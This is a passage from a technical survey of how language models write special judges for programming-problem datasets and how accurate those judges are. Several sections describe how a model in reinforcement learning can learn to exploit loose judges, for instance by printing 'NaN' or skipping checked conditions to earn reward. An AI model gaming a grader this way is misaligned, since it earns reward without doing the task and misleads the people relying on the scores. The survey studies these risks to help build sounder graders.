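The last number is off by 1 and the tolerance allows 2, so matching accepts an output that repeats one node and omits another. The judge from earlier would have rejected this output at the third check, but it doesn't run once matching has accepted the output. A wrong reference output causes a similar failure, because programs with the same bug match it and are accepted without the judge running.

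The order also saves little time on wrong outputs, because they rarely match the reference and nearly all of them go on to the judge. This matters most early in training, when most programs are wrong. The added time is limited because only problems with a special judge have this step, and ScaleBox can skip a program's remaining tests once it has failed one.

For those problems, a grader could keep most of the benefit by accepting only identical text at the first stage and leaving any tolerance for differences to the judge. It would run the judge somewhat more often, but a loose matching rule could no longer accept output that the judge would reject.

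## How language models write special judges

Contest organisers can write special judges by hand because each contest has only a few problems. For *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of AI agents that judge code, researchers prepared 39 USACO problems, writing output checkers for six and using ready-made token comparison for the other 33.

Training sets are much larger. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have public statements and known correct solutions. If exact match is inadequate for a tenth to a third of them, as the earlier counts suggest, 10,000 to 33,000 problems would need special judges. Most of the official judges are unavailable, so dataset builders have language models write new ones.

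Five pipelines do this in different ways:

| Pipeline | What the writing model sees | Which problems get a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleBox, by Zheng and colleagues | The statement, and a judge for another problem as an example | Flagged problems |
| CodeContests+, by Wang and colleagues | The statement | All, but single-answer problems get a ready-made one |
| Klear-CodeTest, by Fu and colleagues | The statement, with formats and samples | Flagged problems |
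| HardTests, by He and colleagues | The statement and a correct program | Flagged problems |
| *AutoCode* | The statement | All |

In all five, the finished judge can read the reference output, but the model writes the judge mainly from the problem statement. ScaleBox, Klear-CodeTest and HardTests use Python for their judges, while CodeContests+ uses C++ with testlib.

### Deciding which problems need a judge

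ScaleBox starts with a classifying prompt. It gives the model the problem statement and two possible reasons for needing a judge: several valid answers, or decimal answers with a tolerance. The model replies in a fixed format. For a problem that asks for any topological order, the reply might be:

```
{
  "reason": "The statement accepts any valid order.",
  "needs_special_judge": true,
  "categories": ["multiple_solutions"],
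  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

The model must answer "true" if and only if it names at least one category. Zheng and colleagues filter by a confidence score, which is 0.9 for clear wording, 0.6 for weaker hints and 0.3 for a guess. The prompt's five example phrases for the first category are all variations on "print any of them", so the model can miss statements without such wording.

Klear-CodeTest uses a single model call to make this decision and write the judge. Its prompt covers more cases than ScaleBox's. It adds problems that allow flexible output formats or answers in any order, and ends with a general category for any problem where simple text comparison isn't enough.

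He and colleagues also show the model a correct program, which can help when the problem statement is unclear. For example, if the program loops over pairs of numbers and prints the first suitable pair, other pairs are probably valid too. But the model might mistake the program's way of choosing for part of the task and write a judge that is too strict.

The agent in CodeContests+ uses only the problem statement to decide whether a problem needs a special judge. *AutoCode* has no such step because its model writes a judge for every problem.

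### Ready-made comparators

If the CodeContests+ agent decides that a problem has only one answer, it chooses one of eight comparators instead of writing code:

| Comparator | What it compares |
|---|---|
| ncmp | Lists of integers that fit in 64 bits |
| hcmp | Two integers of any length |
| rcmp4, rcmp6, rcmp9 | Lists of decimals, with an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ |
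| nyesno | Lists of yes/no answers, ignoring case |
| wcmp | Tokens, ignoring the amount of whitespace between them |
| fcmp | The full text, including spaces and line breaks |

With this choice, a grader can apply each loose rule only to the problems that need it. The integer comparator ncmp allows no error, so it would reject 1000010007.0 for 1000000007, a mismatch that AReaL's grader accepts. A grader can also ignore case on yes/no problems and still check it on a problem about capital letters.

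The agent still has to choose the right checker. If a problem accepts "yes" in any letter case and the agent picks wcmp instead of nyesno, correct programs can fail.

Some single-answer problems don't fit any of the eight comparators. If a problem allows an error of 10⁻⁵, the agent must choose between a tolerance ten times too loose and one ten times too strict. If the output has lines such as "Case 1: 0.5", the decimal comparators can't parse the words, and wcmp allows no error in the number. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent writes its own checker only when a problem has several answers, so it has no good option for these cases.

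### Writing the program

When ScaleBox flags a problem, it uses a second prompt to give the model an example problem with its judge. The model then writes a judge for the new problem by completing a Python template that reads three text files. The finished program returns its verdict as an exit code.

ScaleBox's file names could mislead a model that is writing a judge. ScaleBox puts the reference output in `stdout.txt` and the tested program's output in `answer.txt`, but in testlib, `ans` means the reference output. A model that followed the testlib convention would write a judge that checks the reference output instead of the tested program's, so the judge would accept every program on any test with a valid reference. The template makes this less likely by storing the contents of `answer.txt` under the name `participant_output`.

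Klear-CodeTest also has a template, in which the model fills in a function called `is_valid_output`. The function receives the test input, the program's output and the reference output, and the script prints "True" or "False". The script receives all three texts as command-line arguments, but Linux normally limits a single argument to 128 kilobytes, and a list of 100,000 nine-digit numbers takes about a megabyte. To use these judges on large tests, a grader would have to pass the texts in some other way.

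In HardTests, a single GPT-4o reply contains a function that checks whether test inputs are valid, a yes or no on whether the problem needs its own judge, and the judge's code if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the grader uses the default text comparison. The pipeline also uses the judge earlier, to decide whether two reference solutions agree on an input.

The prompt includes three example problems. In one of them, only some edges of a graph have a direction, and the task is to direct the rest so that the graph has no cycles, or to print "NO" if that is impossible. For a "YES" answer, the prompt's suggested checks are that every printed edge exists in the input and that the printed edges form no cycle. A judge with only these two checks would accept "YES" followed by no edges, so it must also check that every input edge appears in the output.

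The order of the checks can matter as well. Wang and colleagues print a complete checker that their agent wrote for Codeforces problem 152E. The input is a grid with a number of flowers on each square, and some squares are marked as important. The task is to cover squares with concrete so that the concrete connects all the important squares and kills as few flowers as possible. A program prints the number of dead flowers and a plan of the grid. The checker works in this order:

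```
1. Read the grid, the important squares and the reference total.
2. Read the program's total and its plan.
3. If the plan has the wrong width or symbols: wrong answer
4. If the plan doesn't add up to the program's total: wrong answer
5. If the total is above the reference: wrong answer
   If the total is below the reference: fail
6. If an important square has no concrete: wrong answer
7. If the important squares aren't connected: wrong answer
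8. Otherwise: OK
```

The checker should compare the totals (step 5) only after the checks in steps 6 and 7. In the current order, a program that prints 0 and a plan with no concrete gets the verdict "fail", as if the reference output were wrong, because the checker stops before step 6, where it would find that the plan is invalid. This does no harm if the grader treats "fail" as a rejection, but a grader that accepted answers better than the reference would give the empty plan full reward.

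The Python judges in the other pipelines return only yes or no, so they can't report a suspicious reference output separately. Python also makes it easy to catch an error and continue as if the check had passed. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes programs that check tasks carried out by AI agents. Its instructions forbid both using error handling to hide a failed check and writing programs that always give the same verdict.

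A model can make a check too strict by leaving out something the task allows. In one example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs for agent tasks, an agent must submit a credit card application and record why a customer closed an account. The agent may look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing. The generated check's list of permitted tools omits this lookup, so the check rejects agents that use it. A special judge that accepts only some of the valid output formats would make the same kind of mistake.

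### Working without the reference output

*Solvita* (2026), a system of language-model agents for competitive programming, has a model write checkers in C++. The checkers are not allowed to read the reference output, so a wrong reference output can't affect the verdict. If a problem has one answer, the checker computes it by brute force and compares it with the submitted program's output. If the problem has several, the checker tests the output against the problem's conditions.

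This approach suits small tests. A brute-force method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps for 100 numbers, but 10¹⁵ for 100,000. The prompt allows brute force on the grounds that checkers run on small data, but it also includes an instruction not to reject large valid inputs just because brute force would be slow. The approach works poorly on the large tests that expose slow programs, unless the model finds an efficient way to check the answer.

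The prompt's claim that verifying a solution is far easier than computing it is also too general. It fails for optimization problems like the earlier matching problem, where the output alone doesn't prove that no better answer exists. ScaleBox suggests using the reference output when it saves computation, which seems more practical for these problems as long as the reference is correct.

### Revising a judge and choosing between candidates

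Klear-CodeTest sends each judge back to a model for review. Given the problem and the judge's code in a second prompt, the model checks whether the judge handles input formats and boundary cases, follows the problem's requirements, and rejects malformed output. If the model finds a fault, it returns a corrected version of the whole program. Fu and colleagues tried this on 700 special-judge problems from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The corrections mostly made the validity checks stricter and the tolerances more reasonable.

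*AutoCode* instead has the model write several versions and keeps the best. The pipeline builds three kinds of program in turn:

1. **A validator, which checks test inputs.** The model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break the rules. It then writes three validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.
2. **A generator, which produces test inputs.** It covers small cases exhaustively and adds random, extreme and deliberately slow ones. The validator removes any invalid inputs.
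3. **A checker, which judges outputs.** The model writes 40 cases, each with an input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference solution's output and the expected verdict. It then writes three checkers, and the pipeline keeps the one that gives the most expected verdicts.

One problem asks for two perpendicular line segments with whole-number coordinates, each at least K long, inside a rectangle. In a 4 by 4 square, K = 5 is valid because the diagonals are about 5.66 long, but K = 6 is narrowly invalid because no segment that long fits.

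The expected verdicts are a weak point of the method. If the model misinterprets the problem, it can make the same mistake in the 40 cases and all three checkers. The pipeline would then choose a checker because it agrees with the wrong verdicts. The validator can't prevent this because it checks only the inputs.

Cai and colleagues have a model write the judge and the test generator in the same process and revise both over several rounds, so it can adapt the judge as the tests reach more unusual cases. Writing them together also means that one misreading of the problem statement could affect both programs and leave no test that exposes the judge's fault.

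### Interactors

For interactive problems, *AutoCode* builds an interactor instead of a checker. The model first makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing < with ≤ or removing a check. It then writes three interactors. The pipeline gives priority to interactors that accept the original solution, and among those it keeps the one that rejects the most altered versions.

The altered programs can be hard to detect. In one problem, the program must find a hidden tree by querying pairs of nodes. The correct solution gives each node a group label and compares the labels of two nodes. The altered version compares one node's number with the other's label. It passes the sample but fails on many other trees, so an interactor that uses only simple hidden trees might accept it.

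*InteractBench* uses a similar loop, with separate prompts for writing test generators, interactors and altered submissions. It uses another prompt to have a model choose between the candidates, whereas *AutoCode* picks its interactor by counting the results of simulated runs.

### When the first step misses a multi-answer problem

A special judge can help only if the pipeline identifies the problem as needing one. Suppose a problem statement asks for "an order in which to complete the tasks" without mentioning that several orders may be valid. If ScaleBox's classifier labels text comparison as sufficient, the pipeline doesn't write a judge, and correct programs fail if they print a different order from the reference output. Any later test of finished judges would miss this error, because the problem has no judge to test.

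Giving every problem a checker doesn't prevent this. The CodeContests+ agent would probably choose ncmp, which compares integers in order. Wang and colleagues test the checker by giving it the sample output as both the program's output and the reference output. ncmp accepts these because they are identical, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake. In *AutoCode*, a model that treated only one order as correct would label the other valid orders as wrong, and the pipeline would favour a checker that rejects them.

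Missed problems can outnumber faulty judges. In an invented set of 1,000 multi-answer problems, if the first step finds 900 and the model writes a sound judge for 95% of those, 45 problems have faulty judges and 100 have no judge. Even if later checks repaired all 45 faulty judges, the 100 missed problems would still have none.

HardTests and Klear-CodeTest both run more than one correct program on each input, which could help reveal these problems. If the programs print different answers, the problem may have more than one valid answer. But neither team describes using such disagreements to reconsider whether a problem needs a judge.

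He and colleagues require two reference solutions whose outputs mostly agree. On a missed problem, solutions that select among the valid answers in different ways will often disagree, so the problem may be dropped. But the full eight solutions form 28 pairs, and one pair may well select answers in the same way. The problem then enters the dataset with that pair's outputs as the reference, and correct programs that output other valid answers fail.

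In Klear-CodeTest, an input becomes a test only if two reference solutions agree on the output. When they disagree, Fu and colleagues ask the model to correct the program that generated the input, even though that program may be correct. For topological sorting, the model could change the program to generate only chains, which have a single valid order. Exact match would then give correct verdicts on every test, but a solution that mishandles branching graphs might pass them all.

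In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, a model writes Python programs that check mathematical constructions. A language model then helps compare each program with the original problem and every step in between. If the error is in the code, the problem goes back to the code-writing step, but if the task description was already wrong, it goes back to the step that produced the description.

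Code pipelines could do something similar with little extra work. They could run several correct programs on every problem that has no judge, and send the problem back to the classifier whenever the programs give different outputs for the same valid input. This would still miss problems that need a judge if all the available programs happen to give the same outputs.

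## How generated judges are checked and how accurate they are

A judge written by a language model can run without errors and still give wrong verdicts. Builders therefore test each new judge on outputs whose correct verdict they already know. The faults a check can find depend mostly on whether it includes wrong outputs and how plausible those outputs are.

### Checks that a useless judge can pass

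For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues check each judge by giving it the sample output as both the program's output and the reference output. If the judge rejects the sample output, the agent gets the sample and the judge's message and rewrites the judge. This catches judges that crash or misread the output format. It can't catch a judge that accepts wrong outputs, because it tests only a correct one. It also misses a judge that accepts only the reference text, because the two outputs are identical.

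In ScaleBox, a new judge must accept the outputs of reference solutions and reject outputs that are empty or known to be wrong. If it fails, the language model writes another. How much this adds depends on the wrong outputs, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how many they use or where they get them. Suppose the only wrong output is an empty one, and the model has written this judge for the topological sorting problem:

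```
if the program's output is empty: reject
accept
```

The judge accepts the sample output and the outputs of every reference solution, and it rejects the empty output. It therefore passes both teams' checks without reading the graph, although it would also accept an unrelated word such as "banana". The ScaleBox template makes passing this way even easier, because the code it gives the model already tests for empty output and the model only has to keep that test.

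Here is how four faulty judges for this problem would fare:

| Fault | Sample output fed back | Reference solutions and empty output | Known-wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything that isn't empty | missed | missed | found |
| Never checks the arrows | missed | missed | found only if a wrong output lists every node once |
| Accepts only the reference text | missed | found only if a reference solution prints another valid order | missed |
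| Crashes on large graphs | missed | found if the tests include large graphs | missed, because a crash counts as a rejection |

The third fault turns the special judge back into exact match. For the 1,200 ScaleBox problems whose reference solution failed exact match but passed the new judge, the judge must accept at least one answer besides the stored one. For many of the other 1,600 flagged problems, the reference solution probably prints the stored text, so its acceptance is little evidence that the judge accepts other valid answers.

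### Reviewing the code and attacking it

A language model that reviews the judge's code, as in Klear-CodeTest, can detect that the code never uses the graph. It could in principle find any of the four faults. But the reviewer only reads the code, so it can miss a fault, and it can misinterpret the problem in the same way as the model that wrote the judge.

*CodeHacker* describes a stronger method, which combines a model's reading of the code with actual runs:

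1. A model reads the problem and the current judge. It writes a test input, a wrong output that looks right, and a valid output that a rigid judge might reject.
2. The system runs the judge on both outputs.
3. If the judge gets either one wrong, the model rewrites it with the failed case in view.
4. The loop stops after a set number of rounds in a row without a new fault.

The model may mislabel an output and then "repair" a sound judge. To reduce this risk, the system keeps the inputs tiny, makes the model derive the valid output step by step, and has a separate model audit the result. However, tiny inputs won't reveal a judge that fails only on large ones.

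Human experts wrote or patched the judge or the input validator in under 5% of cases, mostly for problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 2000. In some of these, checking an answer is a hard problem, such as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their node names. People also reviewed every judge the loop had changed, so the results below reflect human work as well as automation.

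One of the faulty judges that *CodeHacker* found came from CodeContests+, where it had been through the sample check. The task is to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits, separated by hyphens:

```
Phone number:        1234
Valid output:        12-34
Wrongly accepted:    12-34-
Wrongly accepted:    1 2-34
```

The judge deletes all spaces before it checks the groups, which explains the last line. It then splits the text with a C++ function that drops an empty group at the end, so a trailing hyphen has no effect. *CodeHacker* also lists leading and consecutive hyphens as weak points, but the printed code rejects them because the function keeps the empty groups they produce.

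A trailing hyphen is a likely mistake, unlike spaces inside a group, because a simple loop that prints each group followed by a hyphen always produces one. A program with that loop would pass every test for this problem.

*CodeHacker* tested its revised judges on past submissions to 1,000 special-judge problems from CodeContests+. With the same tests, the new judges raised the TPR from 95.50% to 96.62% and the TNR from 82.08% to 84.04%, so the old judges had rejected some correct programs and accepted some wrong ones. Harder tests then raised the TNR to 96.05%, a gain of 12 points compared with 2 from the better judges. Most of the wrong programs accepted on these problems had therefore passed because the tests were too weak.

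### Known verdicts on real submissions

The most demanding check compares a generated judge's verdicts with those of a contest site or a human-written judge, on programs that people or models submitted. These programs contain mistakes that nobody made up for the test.

Wang and colleagues used their labelled submissions to filter problems. They included a problem in a high-quality subset only if its grader had a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9, and they publish both rates for each problem so that others can choose their own limits. The filter covers the tests and the judge together. It would remove a problem whose judge accepts everything, because the TNR would be far too low.

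The check is less reliable when a problem has few correct submissions. Some problems have only ten, and a grader can reject one of them and still pass. A grader that randomly rejects 20% of correct programs has about a 38% chance of passing with ten submissions but less than a 1% chance with a hundred.

Even a large sample of submissions can miss a fault in the judge if none of them triggers it. Contestants try to solve the problem, so hardly any would print "NaN" in the hope that the judge accepts it. A model in training can produce such an output by accident and be rewarded for it.

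### The ScaleBox test on 27 problems

Zheng and colleagues tested generated judges against human-written ones on 27 problems from AetherCode, a benchmark built from major programming contests. They chose problems that need complicated checking. Four language models wrote judges, with up to 20 attempts per problem, and the team scored only the valid ones, which probably means those that had passed the acceptance checks. The judges then ruled on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions:

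| Model that wrote the judges | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% | 0.828 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% | 0.745 |

The judges rejected between 10 and 27 of the correct submissions and accepted between 30 and 41 of the incorrect ones. These are good results for difficult problems, and much better than those of a judge that accepts every non-empty output, which would have a J near 0.

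The sample is too small to rank the models. There are about ten correct submissions per problem, and one faulty judge can get all ten wrong. A model with 26 perfect judges and one judge that rejects everything would have a TPR of roughly 96.3%, the same as the two best models scored. The gap between the highest and lowest TNR is 11 submissions, or about one problem's worth. Confidence intervals that treat the 529 submissions as independent would be too narrow, because one faulty judge can cause many errors on the same problem.

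The selection also makes the models look better than they are. If only one in ten of a model's judges passed the acceptance checks, 20 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of producing at least one that passes. The table therefore describes judges that passed the checks, not typical first drafts. This is a reasonable measure for a team that plans to use the same process, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attempts the models needed.

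The test also has no result for exact match on the same submissions, so the improvement over that usual method is unknown. Nor does it explain the wrong acceptances. A judge accepts a wrong program only if it accepts the program's output on every test case, yet this happened for 12% to 16% of wrong programs. Some judges may have left out a whole condition of the problem. Or some of these programs may have been too slow for the contest but finished in the sandbox, in which case the judge made no mistake.

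### How many problems get a working judge

Fu and colleagues asked a different question, namely how often the process yields a usable judge at all. For each of the 700 Open-R1 problems that they tried, they generated 100 tests and called the judge valid if it passed more than 95 of them:

| Stage | Valid judges | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 334 | 48% |
| After review by a language model | 426 | 61% |

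The reported gain of 27.5% compares the 92 added judges with the 334 from the first stage. As a share of all 700 problems, the gain is 13 percentage points. After the review, 274 problems (39%) still had no valid judge. Some of these failures may have occurred because large tests exceed the size limit on command-line arguments.

It is unclear what a judge has to do to pass a test. Fu and colleagues report that the review mainly made judges stricter, which reduced false positives. If all 100 tests used correct outputs, extra strictness could only lower the pass count, and the two-line judge from earlier would pass every test. Either the tests included wrong outputs, or the gain came from other repairs, such as better tolerances and fewer crashes.

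The limit of 95 is also too loose for training with all-or-nothing rewards. A judge that passes 96 of the 100 tests counts as valid. But if it wrongly rejects correct outputs on the other four and the grader runs all 100, no correct program can earn the reward. The share of judges safe to use in training could therefore be lower than 61%.

This result could describe judges of similar quality to those in the ScaleBox results, although it appears to conflict with them. If a model has a 48% chance of writing a valid judge on each attempt, five independent attempts give it a 96% chance of writing at least one. The gain from real attempts would be smaller because they are not independent: a model that fails on a hard problem is more likely to fail on it again.

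### AutoCode's 98.7% agreement

*AutoCode* reports the highest agreement with official verdicts, at 98.7% of submissions across 720 recent Codeforces problems. Various language models wrote the submissions, 33 per problem, and a quarter were correct. The grader accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.975.

This figure measures the whole test package. A submission gets the right verdict only if the test inputs are valid and hard enough, the reference outputs are correct, and the judge works. Most of the problems probably have a single correct answer, and for those the judge has little to check beyond whether the output matches the reference.

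Still, the figure limits how inaccurate the judges can be. Suppose a quarter of the 720 problems have several answers, as earlier estimates for Codeforces suggest. If every disagreement fell on those problems, the grader would misjudge about 5% of their submissions. Its error rate there can't be higher than that, and is probably lower, because some of the errors must come from other problems or from inadequate tests. The rate may be low because GPT-5, which wrote these judges, is good at the task, or because the wrong programs were easy to reject.

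All 33 verdicts were right for 85.6% of the problems, so the 300 or so disagreements are concentrated in the remaining problems, about 104 of them. A fault in one problem's package tends to affect several programs, as one would expect if the fault is in a judge or a test.

*AutoCode* tests three candidate judges and selects one. Without the selection tests for input validators and judges, the false negative rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3% and 1.4%, respectively. These increases are within the 0.3-point margin of error, so selection may have no measurable effect when a strong model writes the code. It could help a weaker model more.

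On a second set of 7,538 older problems, this time with packages written by the model o3 and submissions written by humans, agreement fell to 91.1%. The grader rejected 14.1% of correct programs and accepted 3.7% of wrong ones.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Source | Problems | What the rates describe | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 27, all hard to check | Selected judges | 90.0–96.3% | 84.2–88.5% | 0.745–0.848 |
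| *CodeHacker* | 1,000 with special judges | Revised judges with the CodeContests+ tests | 96.6% | 84.0% | 0.807 |
| *AutoCode*, recent problems | 720 of all kinds | Whole test package | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.975 |
| *AutoCode*, older problems | 7,538, none of them interactive | Whole test package | 85.9% | 96.3% | 0.822 |

The 61% from Fu and colleagues doesn't fit in this table because it is a percentage of judges, while the other figures are calculated from programs. Agreement with the official verdict is also a poor substitute for J, because it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect submissions. A grader that rejected every program would have agreed 75% of the time on the 720 recent problems and 50% of the time on the older problems, where half the submissions are correct.

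Even measurements of the same dataset differ widely. For CodeContests+, *AutoCode* found a TPR of 68.4%, Cai and colleagues found 84% to 86%, and *CodeHacker* found about 96%. *CodeHacker* first removed invalid test inputs and ran only C++ programs, with compiler settings copied from Codeforces. Differences in set-up can move the result by more than 25 points, far more than the gap between any two models in the ScaleBox test. Finding out which method produces the best judges would require comparing them on the same problems and submissions.

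### Too strict or too loose

Wang and colleagues observed that their agent's judges rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, and that most errors came from problems with several answers, but they give no counts. In the ScaleBox test, the pattern was the opposite for all four models, with the judges accepting 12% to 16% of wrong programs and rejecting 4% to 10% of correct ones.

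Both could be right, because the checks themselves change the balance. Every pipeline has correct outputs at hand, from the problem statement or from reference solutions, so it can easily find a judge that is too strict. Convincing wrong outputs are scarcer. Take an invented set of 100 first drafts:

| | Sound | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| After a check with correct outputs only | 70 | 5 | 10 |

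Although most of the faulty drafts were too strict, the faulty judges that remain after the check are mostly too loose. A builder who watches the check will mainly see correct answers being rejected, because those are the errors it exposes. The ScaleBox figures describe judges after selection, so they correspond to the second row.

A judge's language and library could also affect its accuracy. The CodeContests+ judges use testlib, whose reading functions reject badly formatted output by default, whereas a Python judge ignores whatever its author forgot to check. The review in Klear-CodeTest mostly tightened its Python judges, which suggests many first drafts were too loose.

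Evidence from other model-written tests suggests that they tend to be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repair tasks in which tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference repair. Running the tests on a known correct solution would have exposed these defects. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient therefore seems to depend on which checks it has already passed, so a builder can't infer this from another team's report.

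### Wrong acceptances during training

DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the judges for the ScaleBox training set, had a J of 0.765 on the AetherCode problems. If its judges made errors at random, learning on such problems would be about a quarter slower. But a judge repeats its errors, as exact match does, so a model can learn to produce the wrong outputs that the judge accepts.

When most programs are wrong, a large share of the rewards can go to wrong programs. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are correct and the judges perform as they did in the test. They would accept 9 correct programs and about 12 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards would go to wrong programs. The share in actual training may be lower, because many wrong programs crash or print obvious nonsense and are easy to reject.

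A judge that omits one condition can do more damage than one that accepts any non-empty output. If any non-empty output is accepted, nearly every program passes, so the rewards within a group are almost equal and the model learns little, though it might drift towards short programs that never crash. A judge that omits one condition still rejects most wrong programs, but it rewards the few that exploit the omission. For example, the earlier shortcut of printing the nodes in numerical order passes when the judge doesn't check the arrows.

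A trick that works on only one problem gives the model in training little to generalize from. A fault shared by many judges is a greater risk, and shared faults are plausible when one model writes thousands of judges from the same template and example. If most of the judges for decimal answers accepted "NaN", for instance, the model in training could learn to print it and earn rewards on most of those problems. None of the accuracy tests looked for faults shared across judges.

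They also do not show how the judges perform on programs from a model that has been training against them. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. Such rates may understate how often a model finds exploitable false positives, and the survey reports no direct measurement of this during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence it cites is from outside reinforcement learning and concerns a checker that works without reference answers. The checker's TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers became stronger.

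The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For generated judges, a team could take problems that also have a human-written judge, save the programs that earned a reward, and check them with the human-written judge. If the share of wrong programs among them rose during training, the model would probably be learning to exploit the generated judges' faults.

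## What special judges change in training runs

Zheng and colleagues used ScaleBox to compare two training runs of the same model on the same problems, one with output matching alone and one with special judges added. This is the most direct way to measure the judges' effect on training. Three other teams trained models with better graders, but they also changed the test inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the judges contributed.

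### The same problems with and without judges

Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They ran the model in non-thinking mode, where it answers without first writing a long chain of reasoning. They sampled 8 rollouts per problem with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts problems, the grader scored 1,024 programs per step.

The team trained on two sets of Python problems. The full set is the 26,000 problems described earlier, 2,800 of which have judges written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The small set contains only the 1,200 problems whose reference solution fails output matching but passes the judge.

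They tested the trained models on two parts of LiveCodeBench. The v5 part has 279 problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and the v6 part has 170 from January to April 2025. Each model wrote four programs per problem. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Training set | Grader | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| Small, 1,200 problems | Matching | 27.24% | 27.94% |
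| Small, 1,200 problems | Matching and judges | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| Full, 26,000 problems | Matching | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| Full, 26,000 problems | Matching and judges | 38.17% | 36.03% |

The judges raised the score in all four comparisons, by 5.9 and 4.4 points on the small set and by 1.0 and 1.9 points on the full set.

The small set is close to a best case for judges, because on every problem in it, matching rejects a program that the judge accepts. Training with matching still improved the model by 2.2 points on v5 and 0.7 on v6. The model can happen to print the stored answers even when the reference solution doesn't. But when all eight rollouts print something else, the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO.

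The run with matching may therefore have fallen behind for two reasons. It had fewer usable problems in each batch, and some updates on those problems penalized correct programs. The experiment can't separate these effects, but a third run that used matching on 1,200 ordinary single-answer problems would have helped. If that run had scored about as well as the run with judges, the main benefit of judges would be that they make more problems usable.

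The full set is closer to what a team would train on, and the gains from judges there are small. On v5, with four programs for each of 279 problems, the scores correspond to 415 correct programs out of 1,116 with matching and 426 with judges. On v6, the counts are 232 and 245 out of 680. Each gain is about three problems' worth of programs. Both v5 and v6 include the problems from January and February 2025, so the v6 gain isn't an independent confirmation of the v5 gain.

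Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. As a rough guide, if every program had the same chance of being correct, two equally good models would typically differ by about 2.0 points on v5 and 2.6 on v6 (one standard error). Both full-set gains are smaller than that, while the small-set gains are about three times as large on v5 and nearly twice as large on v6.

This calculation leaves out two effects. Real problems differ in difficulty, which reduces the sampling error, but two training runs with identical settings also end at different scores, which increases the total error. Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or intervals, so the size of the second effect is unknown here, but it can be large. In the noise experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the interval around a difference was almost five points wide even with four to six runs on each side.

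Zheng and colleagues call the 1.9-point gain from judges on v6 disproportionate, because only about a tenth of the training problems needed judges. One way to check this is to compare the gain with the model's total improvement from training. On v6, training added 6.9 points with matching and 8.8 with judges, or 28% more. On v5, it added 12.1 points with matching and 13.1 with judges, or 8% more, which is slightly less than the share of problems that needed judges. The claim therefore depends on the v6 result alone, a difference of 13 programs.

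The number of problems mattered more than the judges. The model trained on the full set with output matching alone scored 4.0 points higher on v5 and 1.8 points higher on v6 than the model trained on the small set with special judges.

It is also unclear how strictly the baseline matched outputs. It is labeled exact match in the results table but heuristic matching in the abstract, and ScaleBox's own matching stage ignores whitespace differences and allows small errors in decimals. If the baseline made the same allowances, the gains come mostly from problems with several valid answers. If it compared the text strictly, allowing small decimal errors on every problem might have produced part of the gain without any judges.

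The full-set experiment also has no run that left out the 2,800 problems. The run with matching kept them and trained on their faulty verdicts. A run without them would show whether judges do more than prevent the damage from those verdicts, which matters to a team deciding whether to write judges.

The results may not carry over to stronger models. With thinking turned on and no further training, Qwen3-4B scores 54.1% on LiveCodeBench problems from the same months as v5. Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters, reached 38.2% here with judges and the full set. The experiment didn't test models that reason at length. Such a model may solve more of the multi-answer problems and so lose more to output matching, or it may have less to gain from any of these problems.

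### How LiveCodeBench grades multi-answer problems

The test scores also come from a grader. LiveCodeBench compares each output with a single stored answer, even on problems that accept several, which is the weakness special judges are meant to fix. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) noticed this while reading through the results of *GVS5H*, their study of a method in which fresh copies of one model divide up the work on a problem.

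The team used the 100 most recent problems that LiveCodeBench rates as hard, four of which accept more than one output. One asks for a decimal number, and the contest allows a relative error of one in a million. The other three ask for any construction that reaches the best possible value, and the team wrote special judges for them. One of the three asks for a list of non-negative integers that meets a set of conditions and has the smallest possible sum. Its judge checks the conditions and requires the same sum as the reference output.

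The team also fixed a fault in how the grader feeds input to Python programs. The table shows the effect of each fix when a model answers in a single call. No model received extra training.

| Model | Original score | Gain from input repair | Gain from judging four problems | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 88.0% |
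| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.8% | 8.4 | 2.6 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.4% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 70.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 60.0% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 26.0% |

The scores for Opus 5, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6-35B come from one pass through the problems, and the others are averages of five.

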